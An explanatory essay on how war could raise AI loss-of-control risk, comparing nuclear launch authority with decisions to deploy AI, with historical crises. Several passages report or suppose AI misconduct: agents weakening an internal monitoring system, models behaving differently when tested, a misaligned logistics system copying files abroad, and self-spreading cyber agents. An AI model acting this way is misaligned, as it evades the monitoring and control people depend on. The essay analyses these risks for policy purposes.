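American military policy already favours speed. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, wrote to commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", according to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers or operators intend. Air University, a US Air Force institution, reports that Hegseth also described barriers in testing and evaluation as operational risks. His words are good evidence that the Pentagon rewards speed, but they do not show that it has deployed an uncontrollable system.

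A company that objects may lose the work to a competitor. In early 2026 the Pentagon cut its use of Anthropic's Claude models and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). But companies sometimes slow down despite competition. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August after finding potentially critical cybersecurity risks.

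Disclosures in late 2026 suggest that developers cannot reliably control their strongest models, which would make early deployment riskier. OpenAI reported in October that two of its agents had weakened an internal system for detecting misbehaviour, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* describes doubts about control among staff at Anthropic and OpenAI.

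War could make governments accept more of this risk. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, examine how civil wars, proxy wars and other smaller conflicts might lead to a loss of control over AI. They call this the most speculative part of their study and assign no probabilities to it. They argue that an army that is losing ground may prefer a capable system today to a safer one next year. Connecting that system to the army's command, logistics and intelligence networks could let it do much more damage if it has unintended goals.

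This argument depends on leaders fearing defeat more than they fear their own AI. Kempkey and colleagues acknowledge that war might instead make leaders more cautious, because a weapon that fails in battle can get people killed and end careers. Armed forces generally want equipment that behaves consistently. They may also find that safety measures barely reduce performance, which would remove the reason to skip them.

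The demand for reliability protects against systems that break down often, but much less against a system that performs well for months and misbehaves only when it can escape control. Rendall and colleagues note that frontier AI systems can frequently tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes change their behaviour accordingly. A commander could therefore insist on excellent test results and still deploy a dangerous system.

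Kempkey and colleagues are also unsure whether war would add much to the pressure that ordinary competition already creates. Fortune (2026) quotes a former Anthropic researcher as saying that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. If so, a government at war might inherit a poorly understood system from a commercial race that began years earlier.

### More access and less supervision

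An AI system that only summarises reports has few ways to cause a catastrophe. In a long war, though, its operators may gradually give it more to do, through steps that might each be sensible on their own. For example, an army that has lost many of its experienced staff officers might let the system read classified communications to plan deliveries, then let it send orders to depots, and finally stop having people check routine orders because nobody has time.

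Kempkey and colleagues argue that these permissions would help a misaligned system. The information would help it understand its situation, and control over orders would give it more power to pursue its own goals. If humans did not approve each action, they could take longer to notice warning signs.

They find this argument strongest for fragile states, where a long conflict has weakened the administration and AI might replace missing officials. The United States and China have far larger bureaucracies and less need for replacements, but they also have the most capable AI. By contrast, Kempkey and colleagues' argument about smaller wars works only if such systems spread to the countries and groups fighting those wars.

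Giving software more permissions does not always reduce human control. An army could keep a human override and record every order its software gives. AI might even strengthen a weak administration by improving its records and reducing corruption. The effect depends largely on whether the software helps officials supervise or replaces them.

### Failures that nobody can trace or stop

Even in peacetime, engineers may struggle to explain why an AI system did something unexpected, and during a war they would also have to consider sabotage. Suppose a military logistics system starts copying files to computers in a neighbouring country. The engineers might first blame enemy hackers. The system's records would be secret, and outside inspectors could not enter the war zone. Even if the engineers identified the cause, the army might refuse to shut down software it needed to supply its troops.

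Kempkey and colleagues divide such problems into difficulties in noticing the failure, attributing it to the AI and intervening. They add that several interacting AI systems could fail together even if each worked as intended. Leaders who believe that early deployment will bring decisive military superiority may add to these difficulties by building their forces around software they cannot easily replace.

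Better monitoring could help. Satellite images and publicly available data now reveal much about what happens in war zones, and an army can keep a system isolated from other networks. Kempkey and colleagues therefore suspect that intervention may be the larger problem. In a contested area, there may be no authority with both the right to shut a system down and safe access to the computers that run it.

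### Military cyber agents

Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, describe military cyber agents that would plan and carry out attacks on computer networks without human direction. Such weapons would be especially hard to stop. Unlike a drone that escapes its operators, a cyber agent would not run out of fuel or ammunition. If it could copy itself widely, defenders would have to find every copy before they could be sure it was gone.

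The main reasons for states to build such agents are to threaten an enemy's electricity, fuel and water supplies, and to promise automatic retaliation even if an attack killed the government or cut it off from its networks. Dubber and Lazar think automatic retaliation would appeal particularly to smaller powers that cannot afford nuclear weapons. They expect fear of rivals to push states to field these agents before testing is complete. Such an agent would be dangerous after a loss of control partly because it was designed to attack essential services.

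When Dubber and Lazar wrote in 2025, no public evidence showed that any state had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. Critics can argue that such software would be too fragile to survive without help, or too large to spread unnoticed. Dubber and Lazar reply that far simpler self-spreading programs caused more than $14 billion of damage in 2017, and that defenders have failed to notice very large data thefts. They grant that running an AI system across many scattered computers would be slow and difficult, but consider this an engineering problem that a determined state could solve.

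The argument makes a stronger case that a cyber agent could persist than that it could kill many millions of people. Dubber and Lazar define catastrophe broadly, starting with events on the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. To kill many millions, a cyber agent would probably have to disable power and water systems across several countries for a long time. Operators can make such outages less likely by separating their networks and keeping manual controls, as Dubber and Lazar recommend. They have less confidence in an international ban, because cyber weapons are easy to hide and stop being useful once a state discloses how they work.

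### Safety agreements in wartime

A shared limit on the pace of AI development, or a ban on certain systems, would require governments to check each other's compliance. Suppose the United States and China had agreed to let inspectors visit their largest data centres. If war broke out, those data centres might also be used to plan air strikes, and neither government would let the enemy's inspectors in. Both might still fear losing control of AI, but neither could safely assume that the other was holding back.

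Rivalry can weaken cooperation long before a war starts. Rendall and colleagues expect that a race would make joint safety research harder and increase secrecy, leaving the public and outside experts less able to question a dangerous project. Even well-meaning governments may disagree about what is safe. If each decides alone, the least cautious one could release a system that endangers everyone.

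A frightening crisis could also bring rivals together. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow set up a direct communications link and, with Britain, agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. But both governments had survived with their institutions intact, which would be much less certain after a great-power war.

### After a war

Even a large nuclear war would probably leave many survivors and much of the knowledge needed to build AI. Some governments might still have working data centres but not the regulators, courts or independent laboratories that once supervised them. They might also expect their enemies to rearm. A leader in that position could see powerful AI as the quickest way to rebuild the economy and prevent another attack, and have little patience for years of safety work.

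Survivors might instead turn against dangerous technologies in general. This seems more likely if they thought the war had begun by accident, perhaps through a software error, than if they blamed an enemy's aggression. The Second World War produced both reactions. Governments founded the United Nations in 1945, and the United States proposed international control of atomic energy in 1946. The Soviet Union rejected that plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

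A clear victory would bring a different danger, because the winner might control most of the world's remaining advanced AI and use it to watch its population, manipulate opinion and disarm opponents before they could organise. Rendall and colleagues consider lasting totalitarian rule a reasonable fear if one state gains superintelligence, and warn that an American monopoly could empower a dictator at home. If such a regime could never be removed, it might be an existential catastrophe even if the AI obeyed its owners perfectly. A conventional war seems more likely to leave a victor strong enough to impose such a regime than a full nuclear exchange, which could ruin both sides.

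### Whether war would slow AI

War could also delay the most dangerous AI systems by destroying the industry that supports them. Taiwan produces a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a war over the island could cut off supplies to both American and Chinese companies. Attacks on power stations, data centres and undersea cables would slow them further. Companies might be unable to train larger models for years.

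Existing chips would keep working, though, and governments could take them for military use. A shortage might therefore stop the development of new models while armies deployed current ones more widely. It could also alarm the country with fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware, so the delay might not last.

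Delay also does not guarantee safety. In Gan's model, a slower pace reduces the danger because researchers use the extra months to learn how to make AI safer. If they learned nothing, the delay would only prolong exposure to dangerous systems. A war that destroyed chip factories but also moved safety researchers to weapons projects could therefore leave the world with less advanced AI and no better means of controlling it.

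## Who can order a nuclear launch or put a dangerous AI system to use

A US president can order a nuclear launch even if every adviser objects. Nobody has comparable authority over AI. Presidents, military officials and company executives each control some of the decisions that could put a dangerous system to use, and they can reverse many of those decisions if they notice the danger in time.

### From warning to firing

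An American nuclear launch could start in two ways, which the political scientist Peter Feaver describes as the military waking up the president and the president waking up the military. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) reconstructs both from official documents and interviews with former officials.

If another country fired missiles, satellites would detect the heat of the rocket engines almost at once. The data would go to the Pentagon's command centre, to the North American air-defence command in Colorado and to Strategic Command (STRATCOM) in Nebraska, which runs the US nuclear forces. Officers there would judge how likely the attack was to be real and bring increasingly senior people into a conference call. In a massive surprise attack, they would probably add the president immediately. Ground radars could detect the missiles only about ten minutes after launch, so a president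 in a hurry might decide before the radars had confirmed the attack.

The defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, would normally join the call, and the STRATCOM commander would explain the options. Any of them might be unreachable, and the president could ignore them all. The prepared strike options are in a book inside the "football", a briefcase that a military aide carries everywhere with the president. Jimmy Carter complained that the original plans were too complicated for a quick decision, so officials reduced them to a list that a later aide compared to a breakfast menu. The president can also ask for a new plan, but in a crisis planners would have time to prepare only a small strike.

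To give the order, the president uses a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapons. Officers at the Pentagon then write an encrypted message of about 150 characters containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. They could send it within a minute. The launch crews compare it with sealed codes in their safes to check that it is genuine.

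Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and any two crews can fire them even if the other six officers refuse. Land-based missiles could launch about two minutes after the crews received the order and submarine missiles after about 15 minutes, and none could be recalled after launch.

A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service. One from a submarine near the American coast might take half as long. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes of that time to absorb the information and decide how to respond.

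That limit applies only if the president wants to fire before the incoming warheads land. Land-based missiles might not survive the attack, but submarines at sea probably would, and bombers could take off early. In the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), the Biden administration said that a credible response did not depend on launching under attack, and told planners to keep reducing any pressure to do so. A president can wait until after the attack to respond, although the system makes it very easy to launch sooner.

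If the president started the process without any warning of an attack, the technical steps would be much the same, but there would be no deadline. Officers would have time to call other officials and ask why the president wanted a strike.

### Who could refuse

Few people are in a position to stop an order, and none has a veto. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs gives advice but is outside the chain of command for a launch, as General Mark Milley explained to Congress in 2021. The defence secretary might confirm that the order came from the president, but an officer at the Pentagon could do so instead, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021).

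The remaining check is the duty of American service members to disobey unlawful orders. Under the law of armed conflict, a strike must be militarily necessary, must distinguish military targets from civilians, and must not harm civilians out of proportion to its purpose. These standards are open to argument. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, told Knight-Boyle that a strike killing 7 million Russian civilians would be proportionate if it saved 170 million American ones. The president would have to show that the strike would save them. But lawyers review the prepared options in advance, so an officer ordered to carry one out may initially presume that the order is legal.

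Robert Kehler, a former STRATCOM commander, said that if he had received an unexplained order, he would have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake. He considers it implausible that senior officers would simply carry out an illegal order, but he does not rule it out. The Congressional Research Service expects legal doubts to lead to consultations and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

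Launch crews are badly placed to object, because they would not know why the president had given the order. They also risk severe punishment, up to death in wartime, if they refuse an order that turns out to be lawful.

War would weaken the legal check too. Weaver is not very worried about a president who demands a strike when there is no crisis, but he sees little protection against one who becomes erratic during a war, when it is easier to argue that a nuclear strike is necessary. *Trump, Iran, Nuclear Weapons*, a legal commentary published by Executive Functions during the 2026 war with Iran, is more pessimistic. It predicts that government lawyers will approve whatever President Trump wants, as they did when he ordered attacks on boats that he linked to drug cartels. A nuclear strike would be a far more serious thing to approve, but their approval of the boat attacks suggests that legal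 advice from inside the administration would be a weak barrier.

### How one person came to hold this power

Presidential control of nuclear weapons began as a restraint on the armed forces. The secretary of war and the army chief of staff, George Marshall, approved the order to bomb Hiroshima, which President Harry Truman did not personally issue. The day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Marshall wrote that the next bomb was not to be used on Japan without the president's express authority. In 1948 Truman explained that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to use an atomic bomb.

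The National Security Council made this formal policy in September 1948 by adopting the conclusions of a paper called NSC-30. Most of the paper argues against deciding in advance whether to use atomic weapons. One sentence near the end leaves their use in war to the chief executive, "when he considers such decision to be required". It does not require the president to consult anyone. Officials had considered other arrangements. According to The President and the Bomb's *NSC-30, "United States Policy on Atomic Warfare"*, State Department officials assumed in their notes that the decision would lie with the president, the National Security Council and the Joint Chiefs.

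Speed was not yet the reason for giving one person the power to order a nuclear launch in the late 1940s, when the US bomber force expected to need 40 to 45 days to get ready for war. By 1957 it needed two hours, and President Dwight Eisenhower worried that a Soviet attack could come too quickly for anyone to reach him. He gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, first against enemy bombers and later in response to other major attacks.

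Advance permission let commanders retaliate with nuclear weapons if the president could not give the order. But in 1961 an adviser warned President John F. Kennedy that a commander who could not reach him might start a nuclear war alone. Until 1968, standing orders called for an automatic "full nuclear response" against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Lyndon Johnson then narrowed the orders on the unanimous recommendation of his advisers. Later presidents withdrew the remaining permissions, apparently finishing in 1992.

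The present system therefore combines Truman's aim of keeping others from using the bomb with Cold War planners' aim of being able to use it quickly. Because it was designed for these two aims, it does little to slow down the president.

The 2024 guidance reaffirmed the president's sole authority. The Trump administration has since been reviewing nuclear strategy, and the title of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) gives one view of where the review is heading. In November two senators asked the Pentagon for a classified briefing on the review and on any plans for new tactical weapons, according to Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans*. If the United States moved towards limited nuclear war, who decides would matter more, because a president might find a small strike easier to order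 than a huge one.

### The other nuclear-armed states

France is closest to the American model. Its president alone can order a launch, although senior military officers may also take part, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?*. In Britain the prime minister decides. In Russia the president, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff all have access to the nuclear codes. Nobody outside Russia seems to know whether all three must agree, but the system's designers meant to prevent one person from giving the order alone. It is unclear whether a minister appointed by the president would resist him.

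Less is publicly known about China. The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces, and under the constitution its chairman, Xi Jinping, has overall responsibility for its work. It is unclear whether he could order a launch without the commission's agreement. Whether he needs that agreement may matter less since January 2026, when the defence ministry announced investigations of two of the commission's generals. That left only one other member who was not under investigation.

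India and Pakistan both assign the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a council led by the prime minister, and Pakistan's council includes the heads of the armed forces. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons and publishes no launch procedure.

A country that relies on one leader has to consider what happens if an enemy kills that leader before they can order a launch. Britain prepares for this by keeping a handwritten letter from the prime minister in a safe on each missile submarine. The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the "dead hand", which went into service in the 1980s. Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet officer who worked on it, described it as semi-automatic. The leadership would switch it on in a crisis. If sensors then detected nuclear explosions and contact with the leadership failed, a few officers in a deep bunker could launch rockets that would broadcast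 firing orders to the surviving missiles. Russian commanders have said that Perimeter still exists, but its present design is secret.

North Korea adopted a similar idea in a 2022 law. The law gives Kim Jong Un sole command of the nuclear forces, and if an attack endangers the command system, it calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan made in advance. An attack that killed Kim would be the clearest case. "Automatically" could mean that a computer would fire the missiles, or that officers would do so under standing orders, as American commanders could before 1968. In either case, a false report of Kim's death might start a war.

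Perimeter and the North Korean law can put a leader under less pressure to launch quickly, because he knows that retaliation would follow even if he waited too long and died. They also leave the final decision to people or machines with very little information.

### Promises of human control

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Dumbacher, who helped draft the commitment while in government, writes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that it echoed existing US policy. A month later, in Section 1638 of the annual defence act for 2025, Congress declared it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires positive human action.

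The Pentagon's promise in its 2024 report is broader than the one Biden and Xi made. It covers every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision, so it applies to the officers who interpret a warning as well as to the person who gives the order. But it does not keep AI out of warning systems, because software could still sort the radar data as long as a person passed on the result.

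As many as seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made statements of this kind, by looser counts than Chernavskikh and Palayer's. The statements differ in wording, and none provides for inspections. A government could hardly prove that it was complying without revealing how its command system works.

Before Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, two members of Congress, Ted Lieu and Ed Markey, asked Trump to obtain a promise that humans would control nuclear launches, according to The Hitavada's *Urge China to keep humans over AI in nukes, say US lawmakers* (2026). The two governments instead agreed to hold a regular dialogue about AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). They also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, CBS News' *Trump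 and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports. These measures could help in a crisis, for example if an American cyber agent escaped into Chinese networks, but they do not restrict who or what may order a nuclear launch. Xi said at the summit that AI should always remain "under human control", as The Business Times' *'Under human control'* reports, but he was speaking about the technology in general.

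The two leaders went further in Shenzhen in November, agreeing that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This commitment covers much more than nuclear weapons but is vaguer. The Chinese state news agency reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). A commander could satisfy Bessent's version by approving an operation once and letting AI choose thousands of targets afterwards.

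Even a strict promise of human control would not protect against a human mistake. If a president ordered a launch because of a false AI warning, a person would still have made the decision and the promise would have been kept. Officers and crews would then check that the order came from the president, but most of them could not check whether the reported missiles existed. Dumbacher considers the main danger of AI in this field to be false information reaching the intelligence or command system. The promises are still worth having because they rule out a machine that launches by itself, though few governments wanted one.

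### Who can deploy a dangerous AI system

A US president, as commander-in-chief, can order the armed forces to use an AI system, but lower-level officials make most such decisions. A 2023 Pentagon directive required three senior officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The deputy secretary of defense could waive the review for urgent military need. The directive also exempted autonomous cyber weapons, so it did not cover the military cyber agents that Dubber and Lazar fear. A war would make it easier to justify both waivers and a nuclear strike as necessary.

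Company executives usually decide when to release commercial models, though their boards may be able to overrule them. In 2024, for example, OpenAI gave a safety committee of its board the power to delay a release. But when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, it took him back within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave and Microsoft, the company's main investor, offered them jobs. A chief executive may therefore have much more or much less power than the company's rules suggest, depending on whether staff and investors support him.

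In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed over who sets the limits on a model's use once a company has supplied it. Anthropic would not allow the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. After Anthropic refused, Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged this order and the supply-chain label in court.

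Both sides had a reasonable case. An elected government is more accountable than a company, and a general cannot plan an operation around software whose maker might object halfway through. But a lawful use can still be reckless, and the company knew its model's weaknesses better than the generals did. It argued that current models were not reliable enough to control weapons without supervision.

During the dispute, the Pentagon could not immediately make Anthropic change its terms, but Anthropic could not stop it from buying AI elsewhere. OpenAI said its own agreement with the Pentagon contained similar limits. One executive's refusal can delay a dangerous use of AI, but can prevent it only if competitors also refuse.

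### Where the comparison breaks down

A nuclear launch takes one order, which is irreversible within minutes because no one can recall a missile in flight. Deploying AI takes a series of decisions, often over months. Engineers train a model, managers approve its release, an army connects it to military networks, and officers later decide how closely to supervise it. At most of these points someone could say no or undo an earlier step, as when OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026. A company can also withdraw a model from its own servers after release.

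Some decisions about AI are nearly as irreversible as a nuclear launch. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them, so the release can't be undone. An autonomous cyber weapon that spreads by itself would be just as hard to withdraw. A leader who ordered its release would be in much the same position as a president ordering a nuclear launch, but might not realise how much damage the weapon could do.

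Decisions to put an AI system to use also tend to lack a clear final moment. Everyone involved in a nuclear launch would know what they were doing, but officials who widen an AI system's access bit by bit may see each step as routine. Many people then share responsibility for the outcome, and no single refusal would have prevented it.

The risk also depends on how many people can make the decision. Suppose ten developers each have a dangerous model, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that its model is safe to release. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Replacing the most reckless chief executive would help, but the other nine could still make the mistake. The same is true to a lesser extent of nuclear weapons, which nine governments have.

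A single leader is a more direct danger in a nuclear crisis than in AI deployment. Leaders usually influence AI indirectly, by setting deadlines and budgets, granting waivers and dismissing people who object. That influence could still be decisive if a president ordered the armed forces to release an AI weapon that nobody could recall.

### A second signature and limits on first use

The simplest reform would require another official to approve a nuclear launch. Suppose that a president who received a convincing false alarm would wrongly order a launch 10 per cent of the time. If the second official independently made the same mistake 10 per cent of the time, the risk would fall to 1 per cent. But both would probably be looking at the same faulty data, and the official might owe the job to the president. If the official approved 80 per cent of the president's mistaken orders, the risk would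 fall only to 8 per cent.

Requiring a second official's consent could also block retaliation against a real attack. If that official were dead, unreachable or unwilling in one real attack out of ten, the president could not retaliate in those cases. An enemy might even target the official first. A list of substitutes would reduce this problem but add to the confusion about who was in charge. Knight-Boyle also thinks that giving an unelected official a veto would probably be unconstitutional. *Nuclear Command and Statutory Control* (2021), a law article, instead argues for a law requiring deliberation between agencies and defends the constitutionality of such rules.

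These objections are much weaker for a first strike, since the president is not responding to missiles already in flight. Several bills would limit only the president's power to order a first strike. One, sponsored by Markey and Lieu, would ban spending on such a strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised it. Sirota points out in *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* that the bill might also give officers a clear legal reason to refuse a launch order, because they could ask for proof of the authorisation.

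The bill's definition of first use could cause trouble if missiles were on their way but had not landed. It includes any strike that the president orders before the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have confirmed a nuclear strike on the United States, its territories or its allies. Lawyers could disagree about whether missiles in flight amount to a strike, and officers would have to settle the question in minutes. The bill would be clearer if it stated whether a confirmed launch counts as a strike.

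Other proposals rely on the president's own officials. Representative Scott Peters wants the defence secretary to certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and lawful. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, would have the defence secretary certify that the order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal, except when the country is under attack. These officials could act faster than Congress but would be less independent of the president. The president would still have to explain the order to officials who must put their names to it.

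Limits on first use might weaken deterrence in another way. Some American allies have no nuclear weapons and rely on the US threat to use its own if an enemy does them extreme damage, even with conventional forces. If Congress had to approve first, an enemy might doubt the threat, and an ally might decide to build its own nuclear weapons. Dumbacher takes this concern seriously but sees more promise in restraints on first use than in changes to retaliation. She considers a launch through miscalculation arguably more likely today than the massive surprise attack that the present system was built for.

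Giving the president more time to decide could help with false alarms, where requiring a second signature helps least. William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina propose taking land-based missiles off high alert. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems often fail to restart after being switched off, and that in a crisis both sides might race to put their missiles back on alert. A president could also order a retaliatory launch for a later hour and cancel it if no warheads arrived. Dumbacher expects the armed forces to resist this because it might make retaliation look less certain. That worry is less convincing because surviving submarines could still retaliate hours later.

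Knight-Boyle finds serious drawbacks in all the main proposals and concludes that sole authority may be the best system available as long as nuclear weapons exist. Her case is strong for retaliation under attack but less persuasive for first strikes, because a delay of several hours could prevent a disastrous mistake and would rarely leave the country unable to respond.

Requiring a second signature would usually have much smaller drawbacks for AI than for a nuclear launch, since a company or an army can normally wait a few days before deploying a new system. The main objection is that a rival might use the time to get ahead. The rule would also have to cover later changes, such as giving the system access to new networks, and strictly limit waivers, even in wartime. If one official could waive the second signature whenever the need seemed urgent, the rule would fail when a reckless decision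 is most likely.

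## What past crises and statistics show about leaders

A few past crises show how leaders and officers behaved when they feared nuclear war. Social scientists have also compared thousands of leaders, though most of them never had nuclear weapons.

### Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962

On Tuesday 16 October 1962, advisers showed President Kennedy photographs of Soviet missile bases under construction in Cuba. That day he and most of the others in the room leaned towards bombing the bases. By the weekend he had settled on a naval blockade, which gave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, a chance to turn his ships around. The Joint Chiefs still wanted air strikes and an invasion, and nobody in Washington could have stopped Kennedy from ordering them.

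He did not know that the Soviet force on the island had about 40,000 troops, several times the American estimate, and nearly 100 nuclear warheads for short-range weapons that could have hit an invading army. Historians still argue over whether the local commander could have used them without Moscow's permission. The last warheads left Cuba on 1 December, more than a month after the crisis seemed to be over, according to Soviet military documents published in English by the National Security Archive (2013), a Washington collection of declassified records.

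Khrushchev had gambled that the missiles would be ready before the Americans noticed them. On 26 October he wrote to Kennedy that he had taken part in two wars and knew how much death they spread. The next day a Soviet crew in Cuba shot down an American spy plane without asking Moscow, and Fidel Castro urged Khrushchev to strike first with nuclear weapons if the Americans invaded. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev's colleagues in the party leadership went along with his decisions that October, though they could have overruled him and did remove him two years later.

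Participants in the Cuban missile crisis disagreed widely about how close they had come to war. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of war between one in three and even, while his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, later thought it was nearer one in a hundred. The National Security Archive (2024) recounts that Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, came to question whether anyone can manage such a crisis.

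The week of deliberation during the Cuban missile crisis may have mattered as much as Kennedy's character. He leaned towards bombing on the first day and against it a few days later. A president responding to a missile warning would have only minutes to decide.

### The submarine B-59

On 27 October, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine carried one nuclear torpedo. Its batteries were exhausted, and Soviet crews in the area suffered from extreme temperatures and equipment breakdowns, according to the National Security Archive (2012).

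When B-59 surfaced that night, its captain, Valentin Savitsky, climbed to the conning tower with Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of a brigade of four submarines, who happened to be aboard. American planes flew 20 to 30 metres overhead, blinded them with searchlights and fired cannon past the boat. Savitsky thought war had begun. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the brigade, told the National Security Archive's Svetlana Savranskaya in 2012 that Savitsky ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer was blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov could see that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, so he called Savitsky back and calmed him down. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo, according to the archive (2022).

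Ketov was not on B-59, and his account differs from those of three officers who were. Peace News, a campaign magazine, notes that all three described Savitsky ordering the torpedo prepared while the submarine was still under water, then changing his mind and surfacing. None of the three saw what happened on the tower. Arkhipov gave his only known public account in 1997, when he was annoyed that a journalist had published the story. He described the captain's shock but avoided the subject of nuclear weapons and left out his own part. The submarine commanders had also left the incident out of the report they drafted in December 1962.

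Arkhipov probably stopped a frightened captain, Savitsky, from getting closer to firing. The evidence does not support the stronger claim that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world," as Thomas Blanton, the archive's director, said in 2002, according to Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. Savitsky also needed the consent of two other senior officers, Peace News reports, and nobody knows how Kennedy would have responded to the loss of a few ships.

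### Two false alarms

On the night of 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre south of Moscow when a new satellite system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. Petrov had a few minutes to advise his superiors. He told them the alarm was false, because he thought a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles and he did not trust the new system. Ground radars later found nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had probably set off the alarm.

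Petrov could not have launched anything himself. If he had confirmed the warning, it would have gone to the general staff and then to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, who was seriously ill. When Petrov received an award at the United Nations in 2006, the Russian mission there objected that nobody would have ordered a launch on the evidence of a single warning system. That may be true, but governments have a reason to describe their own safeguards as reliable.

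On 25 January 1995 Russian radar detected a rocket rising from Norway, carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Moscow weeks before, but the message had not reached the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile from an American submarine. Officers alerted President Boris Yeltsin, who opened his nuclear briefcase and conferred with his defence minister and the chief of the general staff. He had perhaps five to ten minutes to decide. Within that time, officers saw that the rocket was heading away from Russia, and Yeltsin gave no order to launch.

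Yeltsin disclosed the alert himself the next day. Some writers consider it the closest the world has come to nuclear war since 1962, but sceptics point out that relations with Washington were good in 1995 and that a single missile would have been a strange way to start an attack. It isn't clear that Yeltsin ever seriously considered launching.

In both false alarms, people could compare the warning with something else they knew. Petrov had an idea of what a real attack would look like, and Yeltsin's officers could follow the rocket's path. Software that passed on only a recommendation would make such comparisons harder.

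### Nixon's last weeks

In the summer of 1974, some officials worried that President Richard Nixon was becoming unstable. He was facing impeachment over the Watergate scandal and drinking heavily. He had reportedly told members of Congress that he could pick up a telephone and 25 minutes later millions of people would be dead. His defence secretary, James Schlesinger, later said he had told military leaders to check with him before acting on unusual orders from the White House.

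Nixon gave no order of that kind, and resigned on 9 August. Historians have found no written instruction from Schlesinger, and accounts differ on whether he was thinking of nuclear weapons or of troops in Washington. If Nixon had ordered a launch, the officers would have had to choose between the president's lawful authority and a private request from a cabinet member. The episode shows that people close to a president took the danger seriously, but not that their improvised check would have worked.

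### Putin's decision to invade Ukraine

Vladimir Putin had months to consider the full-scale invasion of Ukraine that he ordered on 24 February 2022. The director of the CIA travelled to Moscow in November 2021 to warn of the likely consequences. But Putin's security services reportedly encouraged him to expect weak resistance, and Russian planners hoped to take control of the country in about ten days. Russian troops gave up their advance on Kyiv after five weeks, and the war has gone on for years.

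Three days before Russia invaded Ukraine, its Security Council met on television. Putin called on the members one by one to support recognising two breakaway regions of Ukraine, and he corrected the head of foreign intelligence, who had stumbled over his answer. Many senior officials reportedly did not know that a full invasion was coming. In theory they could have resisted together, but none of them did.

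During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy used his week of deliberation to hear people disagree with him. Putin had far longer to decide whether to invade Ukraine but apparently heard little disagreement, so the extra time did not keep him from acting on a bad assumption.

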